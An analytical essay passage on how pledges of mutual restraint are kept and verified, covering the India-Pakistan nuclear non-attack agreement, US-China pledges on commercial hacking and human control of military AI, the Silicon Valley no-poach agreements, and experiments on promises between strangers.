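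The dispute over the 1991 agreement began on 15 September 2026, when a Pakistani naval vessel and an Indian warship collided in the Arabian Sea. India blamed the Pakistani ship and cited the three-mile rule, which in effect creates a small moving buffer zone around each ship. Navies have everyday reasons to enter that zone because they like to watch each other closely. India had made a similar protest after two warships touched in the Gulf of Aden in 2011, according to Mint's *What is Article 10?*.

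### Fallout, retaliation and the sceptics

One reason to keep the pledge is that breaking it would be dangerous for the attacker. Some of the most important sites are close to Islamabad and Mumbai, so an exchange of strikes could contaminate a large city on each side and might lead to a much wider war.

These dangers have not prevented attacks on nuclear sites elsewhere. Iran and Iraq attacked each other's nuclear facilities during their war in the 1980s, even though each could retaliate in kind. Those facilities were at an early stage, so an attack risked releasing less radiation. But Russian forces attacked and occupied the working nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, and Mehmood argues that they used the risk of a radioactive release as leverage.

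Toby Dalton, a critic whose case Mehmood sets out, thinks deterrence explains the whole record. In his view, the two countries' openly declared nuclear arsenals now keep them from attacking each other's sites, and satellite images have made the lists obsolete. The early history gives him some support, since India did not attack Kahuta between 1982 and 1985, when there was no pledge but Pakistan was threatening to retaliate.

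Mehmood replies that the legal ban means commanders need political permission before striking a nuclear site, which leaves more time for diplomacy. He also thinks the pledge let both countries spend less on air defences around their sites. But he infers much of this, and says only that the two militaries "presumably" program their weapons to avoid the listed coordinates.

A stronger reply is that deterrence leaves a lot of room for fighting. It did not stop India from bombing air bases in Pakistan, a nuclear-armed country, in May 2025. Two governments fighting a limited war need a shared idea of which targets would make it unlimited, and the agreement identifies one class of them. They might well have guessed this without a treaty, so the agreement probably helps only modestly. It probably helps most after an ambiguous event like the impact in the Kirana Hills, because a government that does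 not want to escalate can treat the event as an accident under a rule that both sides still accept.

### Visibility and separation from other disputes

Visibility alone did not deter India from striking Balakot and Pakistan's air bases, just as it did not deter the Soviet tests of 1961. The Indian strikes were obvious within hours, as an air strike on a working reactor would be, and India announced them. A less direct hit can remain unexplained for more than a year, as the Kirana Hills impact has. A cyberattack could be even harder to trace. The agreement does not mention cyberattacks, and Mehmood recommends a separate ban on them.

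Akhtar and Neog attribute the agreement's survival to its narrow scope. Diplomats can carry it out without holding a meeting, so there is no commission to boycott or payment to stop when one side is angry about something else. The Indus treaty, by contrast, gave India something Pakistan badly needs and that India could threaten to withhold.

The non-attack agreement was not legally separate from the two countries' other disputes, though. In April 2025 Pakistan reserved the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, including this one. Suspending it would have gained Pakistan little, since that would have removed a protection from its own sites and put no pressure on India unless Pakistan also threatened to attack. The 1991 agreement is also fairly narrow, and India says Pakistan has broken it. Keeping a pledge separate from other disputes probably helps, but it works best when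 neither side could gain by linking them.

### An act that was rarely worth doing

The explanation that best fits the record is that neither country had much use for attacking nuclear sites in the wars they fought. At Kargil they fought over mountain heights. In 2002 India mobilised its army to pressure Pakistan, and in 2019 and 2025 it wanted to punish Pakistan for attacks it blamed on militants based there. Chauhan has said that India's aim in 2025 was to land the last blow, and that Sargodha remained a cleared target even after Pakistan had asked for talks (The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026)). Bombing a reactor would have achieved none of these aims and would have risked turning a short war into a nuclear one.

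The temptation to break the pledge, T − R, was therefore probably zero or negative, as it was for Japan and the Soviet Union while both were fighting other wars. In that case, the pledge can hold however unlikely detection is, and even if the parties do not care about the future. The latter matters in a crisis, when governments may expect their relationship to get much worse.

India had a stronger motive to attack in the early 1980s, when a strike on Kahuta might have kept Pakistan from getting the bomb. That motive was fading by the time the two countries signed the pledge, and Pakistan's 1998 tests largely ended it. Pakistan feared an attack just before those tests, which was the last time a preventive strike could have seemed worthwhile.

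The pledge's scope also reflects what was useful to both governments. They agreed to spare reactors, but not to extend the pledge to cities and economic targets, as India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998. Pakistan has the weaker conventional forces and relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation, including against cities, to deter an invasion. In 1994 it asked India to pull back troops, missiles and long-range aircraft in return for the extension, which India would not do.

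A pledge of this kind can still be useful because each government knows its own intentions better than its rival's. Pakistan spent much of the 1980s preparing for a strike that never came. A government that would gain nothing from attacking gives up little by promising not to, and the promise can reduce such fears, which make a nuclear power dangerous to its neighbours.

But the record is weak evidence of how the pledge would fare in a larger war. If one side thought it could destroy most of the other's warheads before they were used, the sites storing them would become the most valuable targets in the country. An attack might then decide the whole conflict, and the logic of the repeated game would no longer apply. The agreement was not designed for that situation, which the two countries have never faced.

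The same reasoning applies to proposals to copy the agreement elsewhere. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told NDTV that such arrangements cannot be transplanted automatically from one region to another. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in Iran to set back its nuclear programme, so a similar pledge there would forbid what one side most wanted to do.

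## US–China pledges on commercial hacking and military AI

In September 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Such theft can be very profitable and the victim may never notice it, whereas India and Pakistan promised not to do something that is easy to see and that neither had much reason to do. Since 2024 American and Chinese leaders have also made statements about keeping humans in control of military AI, where a breach would be even harder to see than hacking.

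### The promise of September 2015

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the pledge on commercial hacking in Washington on 25 September 2015. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains the same sentence, so the two governments had agreed on the wording.

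The hacking pledge still allowed ordinary espionage. Either government could keep hacking the other's ministries, armed forces and weapons makers. It could also steal from a private company, provided it did not intend to help its own companies compete.

Besides pledging restraint, each government agreed to answer the other's requests for help with investigations into malicious cyber activity. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review those answers, and a hotline would handle problems with requests. These terms gave a victim somewhere to take a complaint, which the agreement between India and Pakistan does not provide, but they gave neither side a right to inspect anything.

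The promise was mutual in form, but Obama said in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) that his government already did not spy for commercial gain. If that was true, only China had to change its behavior. The United States also needed some other way to enforce the pledge, because answering a breach in kind would have meant starting to steal secrets for American companies.

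In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let his government freeze the property of people responsible for serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that officials were drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, Obama called the alleged thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop". He kept the threat of sanctions in place after the September summit with Xi, saying that he could use them "either retrospectively or prospectively" and that the question now was "are words followed by actions?"

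Obama said Xi had told him that China's leader could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people. That is reasonable, but it also suggests how a government might deny a breach, because the pledge covers only theft that the government conducts or "knowingly" supports.

### A decline that began before the pledge

The best-known evidence on compliance is *Redline Drawn* (2016), for which the American security company FireEye reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or in its interests. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins to computer networks between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The number had fallen sharply. A Reuters report carried by Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), put the drop at 90 per cent in two years and said China appeared to be keeping its word.

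But the decline in break-ins began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. They dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought the Chinese side might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment during the summit.

Break-ins also continued between September 2015 and June 2016, when 13 of the groups entered corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One spent months inside an American technology company and gathered files on navigational software, apparently to copy them out. Others got into semiconductor firms, although FireEye did not see them take anything. A senior American official quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* said the government was not yet ready to declare China fully compliant.

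### The charges of December 2018

On 20 December 2018, American prosecutors announced charges against two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* identifies them as members of the hacking group APT10. They allegedly worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service.

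Prosecutors alleged that from about 2014 the group had broken into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. The hackers installed malware disguised as ordinary system files and stole administrators' passwords, which gave them access to the networks of the providers' clients. They packed the data they wanted into encrypted archives and moved it through other victims' computers before extracting it. The victims were in at least 12 countries and included a biotechnology company, a mining company and a global financial institution.

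The group's hacking allegedly continued into 2018, more than two years after the pledge. American officials may have known about it and complained in private before these charges.

Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the activity violated China's commitment. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, he noted that many of the targeted companies worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" policy aimed to develop. The secretaries of state and homeland security were more cautious, expressing concern in their joint statement, the U.S. State Department's *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers* (2018), that the activity violated the pledge.

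That caution was justified, because the charges also covered conduct that the pledge allowed or that began long before it. The hackers allegedly took personal details of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, which looks like ordinary espionage. Another alleged campaign, against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, began in 2006. The charges are also unproven, and Rosenstein could only hope that the two men would one day face a court. As a penalty for a breach, the charges were much milder than the sanctions Obama had threatened.

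China denied the US charges of cyber espionage. Zhou (2018), in *US fabricated cyber espionage charges, Beijing says*, quotes Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying as saying that the Americans were "fabricating facts out of thin air". According to Global Times, a state-run newspaper, she said the Chinese government had never stolen trade secrets or supported anyone who did. She also accused the United States of monitoring and stealing information on a large scale. Even if that was true, such spying would break the 2015 pledge only if it was meant to help American companies.

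Unlike the nuclear test moratorium, the hacking pledge has had no clear end. The United States says China broke the pledge, but China denies this.

### What an accuser has to show

To prove a breach, the United States has to show four things:

- that someone stole business secrets by hacking
- that the thief was in China, or working for it
- that the Chinese government carried out the theft or knowingly supported it
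- that the purpose was to give companies a competitive advantage

Attribution means working out who was behind an intrusion. FireEye's analysts wrote that they never find a "smoking gun". They gradually build a case from shared tools, language settings in the malware, the hackers' working hours and the servers they use. Hackers can plant false clues, though the analysts thought that human error often gives them away.

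Linking the hackers to the government is harder. The groups FireEye followed included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and the company doubted that the state directed or supported them all equally. One victim was a privately held Chinese conglomerate. An analyst in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* explains that governments often work through contractors, which makes their role very difficult to find.

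The purpose of a theft may be the hardest of the four to establish. Navigational technology can help a civilian manufacturer as well as a navy, and the Japanese and South Korean conglomerates that Chinese hackers targeted also make products with military uses. Investigators would need to know what happened to the files after the theft, but they cannot observe that.

Proving a breach takes several steps, and each can fail. Suppose victims notice 60 per cent of thefts and investigators trace 70 per cent of those to China. Suppose investigators can link half of the traced cases to the government, and show a commercial purpose in half of those. The chance of proving a breach is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 10.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but the result is slightly below the 11 per cent detection chance that even the mildest temptation, T = 5, required in the repeated game.

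A thief who strikes often is more likely to be exposed. If each of twenty independent thefts had a 10.5 per cent chance of being proved, the chance of proving at least one would be 89 per cent. Real thefts are not independent, but analysts build their cases by linking many intrusions. A pledge like this one may therefore deter mass theft better than a few carefully chosen thefts. FireEye described roughly that pattern in 2016, when it called the threat from China "less voluminous but more focused".

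### Why the hacking fell

The pledge cannot have caused a decline that started in mid-2014. It may have helped keep the numbers down afterwards, but at least three other explanations are plausible.

American pressure may have contributed to the decline in Chinese hacking. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges it had brought against employees of a foreign government. The decline began within weeks or months, and the later threat of sanctions could have reinforced it. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, thought the threat of sanctions was one of several causes.

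Xi may already have been bringing the hackers under control for his own reasons. He was centralising China's military cyber units, and his anti-corruption campaign was aimed partly at officers who used state resources for their own ends. Some of the commercial theft may have been for private profit. If so, Xi promised Obama something he already wanted, and he had less reason to break the pledge than it seemed. The timing fits this explanation less well, since the main reorganisation of the cyber units came at the end of December 2015, when the decline in hacking was well under way.

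The fall in recorded break-ins may partly reflect better concealment. FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, which depended on who its customers were. After a 2014 report exposed one group's favourite tool, the group developed replacements, some of them harder to detect. The alleged APT10 campaign against service providers also began in about 2014, just as FireEye's numbers started to fall. One break-in at a provider could open the networks of many clients, so fewer recorded break-ins need not mean less theft. The hackers charged in 2014 were soldiers, whereas those charged in 2018 allegedly worked with an intelligence ministry, so some of the work may have moved from the army to a more careful organisation.

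Concealment probably doesn't fully explain the drop in observed break-ins. At least one group used the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016, and FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change in methods. But investigators would see fewer break-ins under any of these explanations, so counting break-ins cannot distinguish between them. Evidence about orders inside the Chinese government, or about who used the stolen files, might.

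American pressure seems the most likely cause of the initial fall, because it fits the timing best. The pledge probably had a smaller effect. It let China give way to that pressure without admitting theft, and it gave the United States an agreed standard to cite in 2018.

### Two statements about military AI

A meeting between Joe Biden and Xi in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 produced what Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters was the first US–China statement on AI and nuclear weapons (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). In Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi reached what American officials describe as a broader understanding.

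| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, on nuclear weapons | Humans need to keep control over the decision to use them | The same |
| Lima, on other military AI | Both countries need to develop it prudently and responsibly | No equivalent |
| Shenzhen | Humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI | AI should always remain under human control |

The nuclear sentence is almost identical in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), so the two sides had probably agreed on it. It is weaker than the 2015 hacking pledge, in which each government said what it would not do, because the two presidents in Lima affirmed "the need to maintain human control" without promising anything specific.

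The American account of the Shenzhen meeting comes from an interview Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, short for "super intelligence". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed a human must be involved before any major operation is launched. These promises differ, because an AI system that picked targets by itself in a minor skirmish would break the first but not the other two.

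Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, without singling out military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese readout also promised closer cooperation on AI, while the United States had not yet published its own readout.

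Neither government appears to have released an agreed text. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may have accurately described what the two presidents said, but without a text, China could later deny, in good faith or bad, making the promise he described.

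### A channel for incidents, and no brakes

In September 2026, two months before Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on a more practical measure. After their summit in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

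The channel, like the 2015 hotline, is a small positive commitment. It might be useful after an accident. If a software fault caused an American drone to fire on a Chinese ship, the United States could use the channel to explain before China concluded that the attack was deliberate, though China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

Trump said none of this would limit AI development. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead and China wanted to stop its progress. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he had also rejected global rules on AI.

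A mutual halt to AI development could in principle preserve the American lead, as a halt to nuclear testing would have done in 1958. But the United States would need to know that China had stopped, and would have to give up any further gains it expected.

Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Keeping it separate from other disputes would probably help it last, as seems to have happened with the pledge between India and Pakistan. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. The understanding also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", and Trump has about two years left in office.

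### Seeing who made a decision

The Shenzhen understanding rules out decisions made without a human step, which is hard for outsiders to check because they see only the result. They can detect an atmospheric nuclear test or an air strike, but a missile makes the same crater whether an officer or a computer chose the target.

Inspecting a drone would not establish whether a human will approve its strikes in a war, because the same drone might have one mode that requires an operator's permission to fire and another that does not. Its owner could demonstrate the first mode to an inspector and switch to the second when a war began. Records of who approved each strike would be more informative, but the military that keeps them could alter them. It would also be reluctant to share them, since they would reveal to a rival how quickly its forces can act. A limit on who makes a decision leaves very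 few physical traces that outsiders might check, unlike some other limits on AI, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model.

Even an inspector with full access would have to decide what counts as human involvement. An officer who studies each target before approving it is clearly involved, but one who approves five hundred targets in one sitting, or has ten seconds to accept the computer's recommendation, is much less so. It is easier to tell which act the nuclear statement covers, because using a nuclear weapon is a single, unmistakable event. But an observer who saw the explosion still could not tell who or what had ordered it.

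When detection is this unlikely, a pledge can hold only if the temptation to break it is very small. With the values used earlier (R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9), a 1 per cent chance of detection per period deters a breach only if the temptation, T − R, is 0.18 or less. The smallest temptation in the table is more than ten times that.

Governments may well have little temptation to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders generally want to keep that decision for themselves, and a faulty machine could destroy their own country. The main exception would be a government that feared a surprise attack might kill its leaders before they could respond. Such a government might find automatic retaliation attractive.

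The temptation to remove human control is stronger in conventional fighting and will probably grow. Some ships already have defences that can fire automatically, because an incoming missile may leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. A drone that needs human approval to attack cannot do so if the enemy jams its radio link. Commanders now have their own reason to keep people involved, because AI systems make mistakes. As the systems become more reliable, that reason will weaken, and keeping the promise will mean giving up more military advantage. Each side may also suspect the other of having already removed its human operators, and would have trouble proving that it had kept its own.

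The AI pledges are too new to have faced a real test. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Lima statement, and the Shenzhen understanding was about two weeks old in early December 2026. Neither government is known to have broken the pledges, but this is no evidence that they would hold in a war. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could agree on a text.

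## The hiring agreements among Silicon Valley firms

Between about 2005 and 2009, seven companies in and around Silicon Valley pledged in pairs not to approach each other's employees about jobs. A breach of these pledges was much easier to detect than commercial hacking. The pledges were illegal, so the companies could not ask a court to enforce them, and several of the companies competed fiercely for the same engineers. Even so, the pledges seem to have mostly held until the US Justice Department began investigating in 2009.

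The best evidence comes from a later class action by technical employees of the seven companies. The companies settled before trial, so no jury weighed the evidence. But Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted many of the executives' emails in two rulings, the 2013 *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Supplemental Motion for Class Certification* and the August 2014 *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlements*.

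### What the firms promised

The practice seems to go back to the mid-1980s, when the film director George Lucas sold the computer division of his company, Lucasfilm, to Steve Jobs, who renamed it Pixar. Lucas did not want a "bidding war" for staff, because he thought his profit margins were too thin. Lucasfilm and Pixar agreed not to cold-call each other's employees, and not to raise an offer to one of the other's employees if the current employer matched it. They also accepted a small duty to act, which was to tell each other when they made such an offer.

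Jobs, who also ran Apple, then spread the ban on cold calls to other companies. The start dates below are the latest possible, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010) and, for Lucasfilm, its separate *Complaint* (2010). Emails from the class action suggest that Google's pledges to Apple and Intel date from 2005.

| Pair | In force by | Who had to refrain |
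|---|---|---|
| Lucasfilm and Pixar | January 2005 | Both |
| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | Both |
| Apple and Google | 2006 | Both |
| Apple and Pixar | April 2007 | Both |
| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | Google only |
| Google and Intel | September 2007 | Both |

A cold call meant any direct contact, including by email, with an employee of the other company who had not applied for a job. The ban covered all employees in all locations and had no end date, so recruiters had little room to argue about what it meant. Employees could still apply for jobs on their own initiative.

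Some companies went further than the ban required. Pixar asked Jobs for permission before making offers to Apple employees, even those who had applied on their own. In 2006 Google dropped a plan for an engineering centre in Paris because Jobs did not want it to hire a few former Apple engineers for it.

### The gain from poaching and the gain from restraint

Cold calls were valuable because many of the best engineers were not looking for a new job. Google hired several thousand people a year between 2006 and 2009 and employed as many as 800 recruiters. Shortly before its agreement with Apple, it had concluded that it would "need to drain competitors" to hire engineers fast enough. Adobe's staff thought Apple would be a great place to recruit from and regretted that their chief executive's agreement with Jobs ruled it out.

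But the companies also saved money by leaving each other's staff alone. Each placed its employees in grades with set salary ranges and tried to pay people in similar jobs about the same. A company that raised one engineer's pay to match an outside offer might have to raise many others' too. Edwin Catmull, Pixar's president, testified that soliciting employees "messes up the pay structure". Meg Whitman, who ran eBay, complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, that Google was driving up salaries across the valley. A year later Google added eBay to its list of companies not to call.

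The saving from the pledges could outweigh the gain from breaking one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees who would earn $100,000 each without the pledges, and the pledges lower pay by 5.6 per cent, saving the company $56 million a year. Suppose also that by breaking a pledge it could hire 50 engineers, each worth $200,000 more to it than the person it would otherwise have hired, for a one-time gain of $10 million. With δ at 0.9, a 2 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter the breach if detection ended all the pledges. If detection cost the company only a quarter of the saving, the chance would have to be about 8 per cent. The 5.6 per cent comes from a study of these agreements, and the other figures are invented.

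### How breaches came to light

Detection was probably much more likely than that. To break the pledge, a recruiter had to contact an employee of the other company. Many of those approached would stay in their jobs, and any of them could show the message to a manager. If one in ten did so, a recruiter who approached twenty people would have an 88 per cent chance of exposure. The message would also usually identify the recruiter's employer, so the other company would avoid the problem of attribution that makes hacking so hard to prove.

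In 2007 a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer, and Jobs forwarded the message to Schmidt. Apple's head of human resources had asked her recruiters to tell her if they heard of Google recruiting from Apple. She also told them to "honor our side of the deal".

An employee's departure was less conclusive evidence of a broken pledge, since the employee might have contacted the new employer first. When an Intel manager complained in September 2007 of losing many people to Google, Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, passed the complaint to Schmidt and asked for help. Schmidt had his recruiting team investigate, and promised Otellini the next day that Google would fire any recruiter who had called Intel employees.

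Some complaints were false alarms, at least according to the accused company. In 2006 Jobs heard that Google's new phone software group was recruiting from Apple's iPod team. Google investigated and reported no breach. It told Intuit the same each time Intuit complained, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010). Although Google was judging its own conduct, Apple and Intuit seem to have accepted its answers, or at least to have kept their agreements. This was much more forgiving than ending the pledge at the first accusation.

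Because the agreements were illegal, records that could reassure a partner could also help a prosecutor. Pixar's executives told their staff to keep a paper trail in case Apple accused them of a breach. Schmidt wanted Google to share its list with competitors only by word of mouth, because he did not want a paper trail "over which we can be sued later".

### Retaliation and discipline

In February 2005 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, learned that Google was trying to recruit from the team that made Apple's web browser. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin recounted that Jobs told him "if you hire a single one of these people that means war". Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, stopped all recruiting from Apple, and Apple put Google on its "hands-off" list.

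Three months later Jobs complained that Adobe was recruiting from Apple. Bruce Chizen, Adobe's chief executive, suggested that they protect only senior employees. Jobs replied that he would tell his recruiters they could approach everyone else at Adobe, and Chizen immediately agreed to protect all employees on both sides. Chizen had predicted that if he refused, Jobs would "deliberately poach Adobe just to prove a point". Apple could have begun this retaliation in kind within days.

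The chief executives also had to control their own recruiters, who were hired to find good people and might gain from a breach even if the company lost. The Google recruiter who had contacted the Apple engineer in 2007 was fired "within the hour", and Google made a public example of the case. Schmidt apologised to Jobs, who forwarded the apology to a colleague with a smiley face. Schmidt also had another recruiter fired for approaching an executive at eBay. Quick punishment made it easier for the other company to treat the breach as one person's mistake.

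The executives also knew each other well. Otellini sat on Google's board, and Bill Campbell chaired Intuit's board, was a director of Apple and advised Google. A company that broke its pledge might therefore damage several business relationships. These ties make the case less representative of rivals in general, and the pledge between Apple and Pixar is particularly weak evidence because Jobs had led both companies.

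### Palm and Facebook refuse

In August 2007 Jobs asked Edward Colligan, the head of the phone maker Palm, to agree that neither company would hire the other's employees at all. Jobs suggested that Apple might sue Palm for patent infringement if it refused. Colligan answered that the proposal was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal", and that Palm could sue over its own patents. Jobs reminded him that Apple had far more money and advised him to look at Apple's patents before deciding, but Colligan still refused.

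Google had a similar problem with Facebook, which was growing quickly and hiring many of Google's staff. In March 2008 Google's recruiting director discovered that Facebook was cold-calling an important engineering team. He suggested proposing a mutual ban, paying the team more to stay, or calling Facebook's employees with "no holds barred". Campbell wanted a truce. That August a Google executive, Jonathan Rosenberg, pressed Sheryl Sandberg, who had left Google to become Facebook's chief operating officer, to "substantially lower the rate" at which Facebook hired from Google. She declined, according to iTnews' *How Facebook avoided Google's fate in talent poaching class action*. Rosenberg confirmed in testimony that he had not got what he wanted (BenefitsPRO, 2014).

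Facebook probably had less to gain than Google from an agreement not to recruit each other's employees. Facebook was smaller and needed to grow, so it had many more people to hire from Google than Google could hire from it.

Google had no pledge with Facebook, so it had to compete for staff. In 2007 Brin announced that any employee with an offer from Facebook would get a counteroffer within an hour. In 2010 Google raised the base salary of all its salaried employees by 10 per cent and gave everyone an immediate $1,000 bonus. Its head of personnel said that higher pay would help keep staff and that start-ups lacked the cash to match it. Koh treated the raise as a response to Facebook's hiring, though Google's agreements with other companies were also under investigation by then. Either way, one competitor outside the pledges could undo much of the savings they brought.

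### The effect on pay

The economist Matthew Gibson estimated how much the agreements reduced salaries, using reports that employees had submitted to Glassdoor. As he explains in IZA World of Labor's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley*, he compared pay at the colluding companies with pay at others, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, before and after the federal investigation. If pay in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, any extra rise at the colluding companies after the investigation shows how much the agreements had reduced it. Gibson (2024) estimates that the agreements reduced salaries by 5.6 per cent.

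The estimate could be too high if some of the later rise, such as Google's in 2010, would have happened anyway because of Facebook. It could also be too low, because weaker competition for engineers may have held down pay at Amazon and the other comparison companies. But an effect of roughly this size is good evidence that the companies mostly kept their promises, since a ban that recruiters ignored would hardly have changed pay.

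The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* reports Gibson's estimate that affected workers lost about $28,000 each over five years, or at least $3.1 billion in total. Edward Leamer, the employees' expert in the class action, had estimated a total of $3.05 billion, but for about 64,500 people, or some $47,000 each. The two methods therefore produced similar totals but different losses per worker.

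### How the law ended the pledges

The Justice Department sued six of the companies in September 2010 and Lucasfilm that December. Google defended its policy as a way to keep good working relationships with partner companies, according to Search Engine Land's *Let The Cold Calling Begin*. American law allows rivals to limit recruiting if a legitimate joint project needs it, but these bans covered every employee, including people with no part in any joint project, and Koh found no document that linked the bans to one.

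The first six companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The final judgment in the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al*, dated 17 March 2011, barred them from making such agreements for five years. They could still limit recruiting as part of a real collaboration with a supplier or partner, but a written limit had to name the project, cover only the people working on it and have an end date. The government won no money for the employees, who had to sue for it themselves.

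Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit settled the class action for $20 million in 2013. The other four companies agreed to pay $324.5 million, but Koh rejected the deal in August 2014 as too low. She calculated that they would have to pay at least $380 million to match the rate of the earlier settlements, and the employees' case had become stronger since then. In March 2015, in *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, she gave preliminary approval to a new settlement with the four. The settlements totaled $435 million, according to the Upjohn Institute.

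That payment is about 14 per cent of what Gibson thinks the employees lost, so the companies may have gained far more from the agreements than they paid. A trial could have cost them much more, because the law triples antitrust damages, which would have raised Leamer's figure to more than $9 billion.

The agreements seem to have been holding when the government stepped in. By 2007 Apple was selling phones and Google was developing phone software, yet the two companies kept honouring their pledge about staff. The pledges ended because they harmed employees, who had never agreed to them and mostly did not know about them.

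### When restraint costs the firms money

Both companies in a pair were usually better off with the pledge than without it (in the notation of the repeated game, R was well above P), because their employees bore most of the cost. The case is therefore limited evidence about pledges that cost the companies money, such as a promise to delay a profitable product because it might harm the public.

Each company would have done better by breaking its hiring pledge while the other side kept to it, but the companies still kept their pledges. A pledge is harder to sustain when it leaves both companies worse off than if neither had signed, so that R is below P. Both would then want the pledge to end, and better monitoring could not save it. An outside authority would have to penalise breaches or pay the companies to comply.

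A delay might still benefit both companies if it spared them an expensive race or an accident that would discredit the whole industry. But this benefit could be small or hard to estimate, whereas a company can see its wage bill every month. With δ at 0.9 and a temptation of 2, even certain detection would not sustain the pledge if mutual restraint were worth only 0.2 more per period than mutual breach.

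The companies' methods would transfer to a pledge that protects the public more readily than their motives would. A clear ban, direct contact between chief executives and quick discipline of staff could help such a pledge. These methods worked for the hiring agreements partly because each cold call reached someone at the injured company, so that company could learn of the breach. If a company secretly continued work on a product it had promised to delay, its rivals might not find out until the launch.

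If a pledge to protect the public was lawful, the companies could publish its terms and keep records for an outsider to inspect. Their employees might also help enforce it by reporting breaches. In Silicon Valley, employees had reason to want the pledges broken, and the companies hid the pledges from most of them. It is not certain that a pledge to protect the public would be lawful, since antitrust law can also apply to AI developers that coordinate on safety.

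## Laboratory games and models of AI races

The companies in the Silicon Valley hiring agreements had incentives to keep their promises, including savings on pay and friendships between their chief executives. Experimenters can remove most of those incentives and measure how much a promise alone affects behavior. Theorists can work out what rival AI companies would do under stated assumptions, but they have to choose the numbers in their models themselves.

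### Promises between strangers

In 2006 the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg published an experiment on promises in which pairs of strangers played a game once. Player A could end the game immediately, giving both players $5, or let player B decide. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolled, B received $10, and A had a five-in-six chance of receiving $12 and a one-in-six chance of receiving nothing.

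An A who got nothing could not tell whether B had taken the money or had rolled and been unlucky, so B could gain $4 by cheating without being found out, and had no future relationship to protect. Even so, 44 per cent of the Bs rolled. When each B could first send A a written message, which many used to promise to roll, the figure rose to 67 per cent, and the share of As who trusted B with the decision rose from 56 to 74 per cent. With only about 45 pairs in each group, the true effects could be much larger or smaller. Charness and Dufwenberg think that a promise raises the other person's expectations and that people feel guilty about disappointing them.

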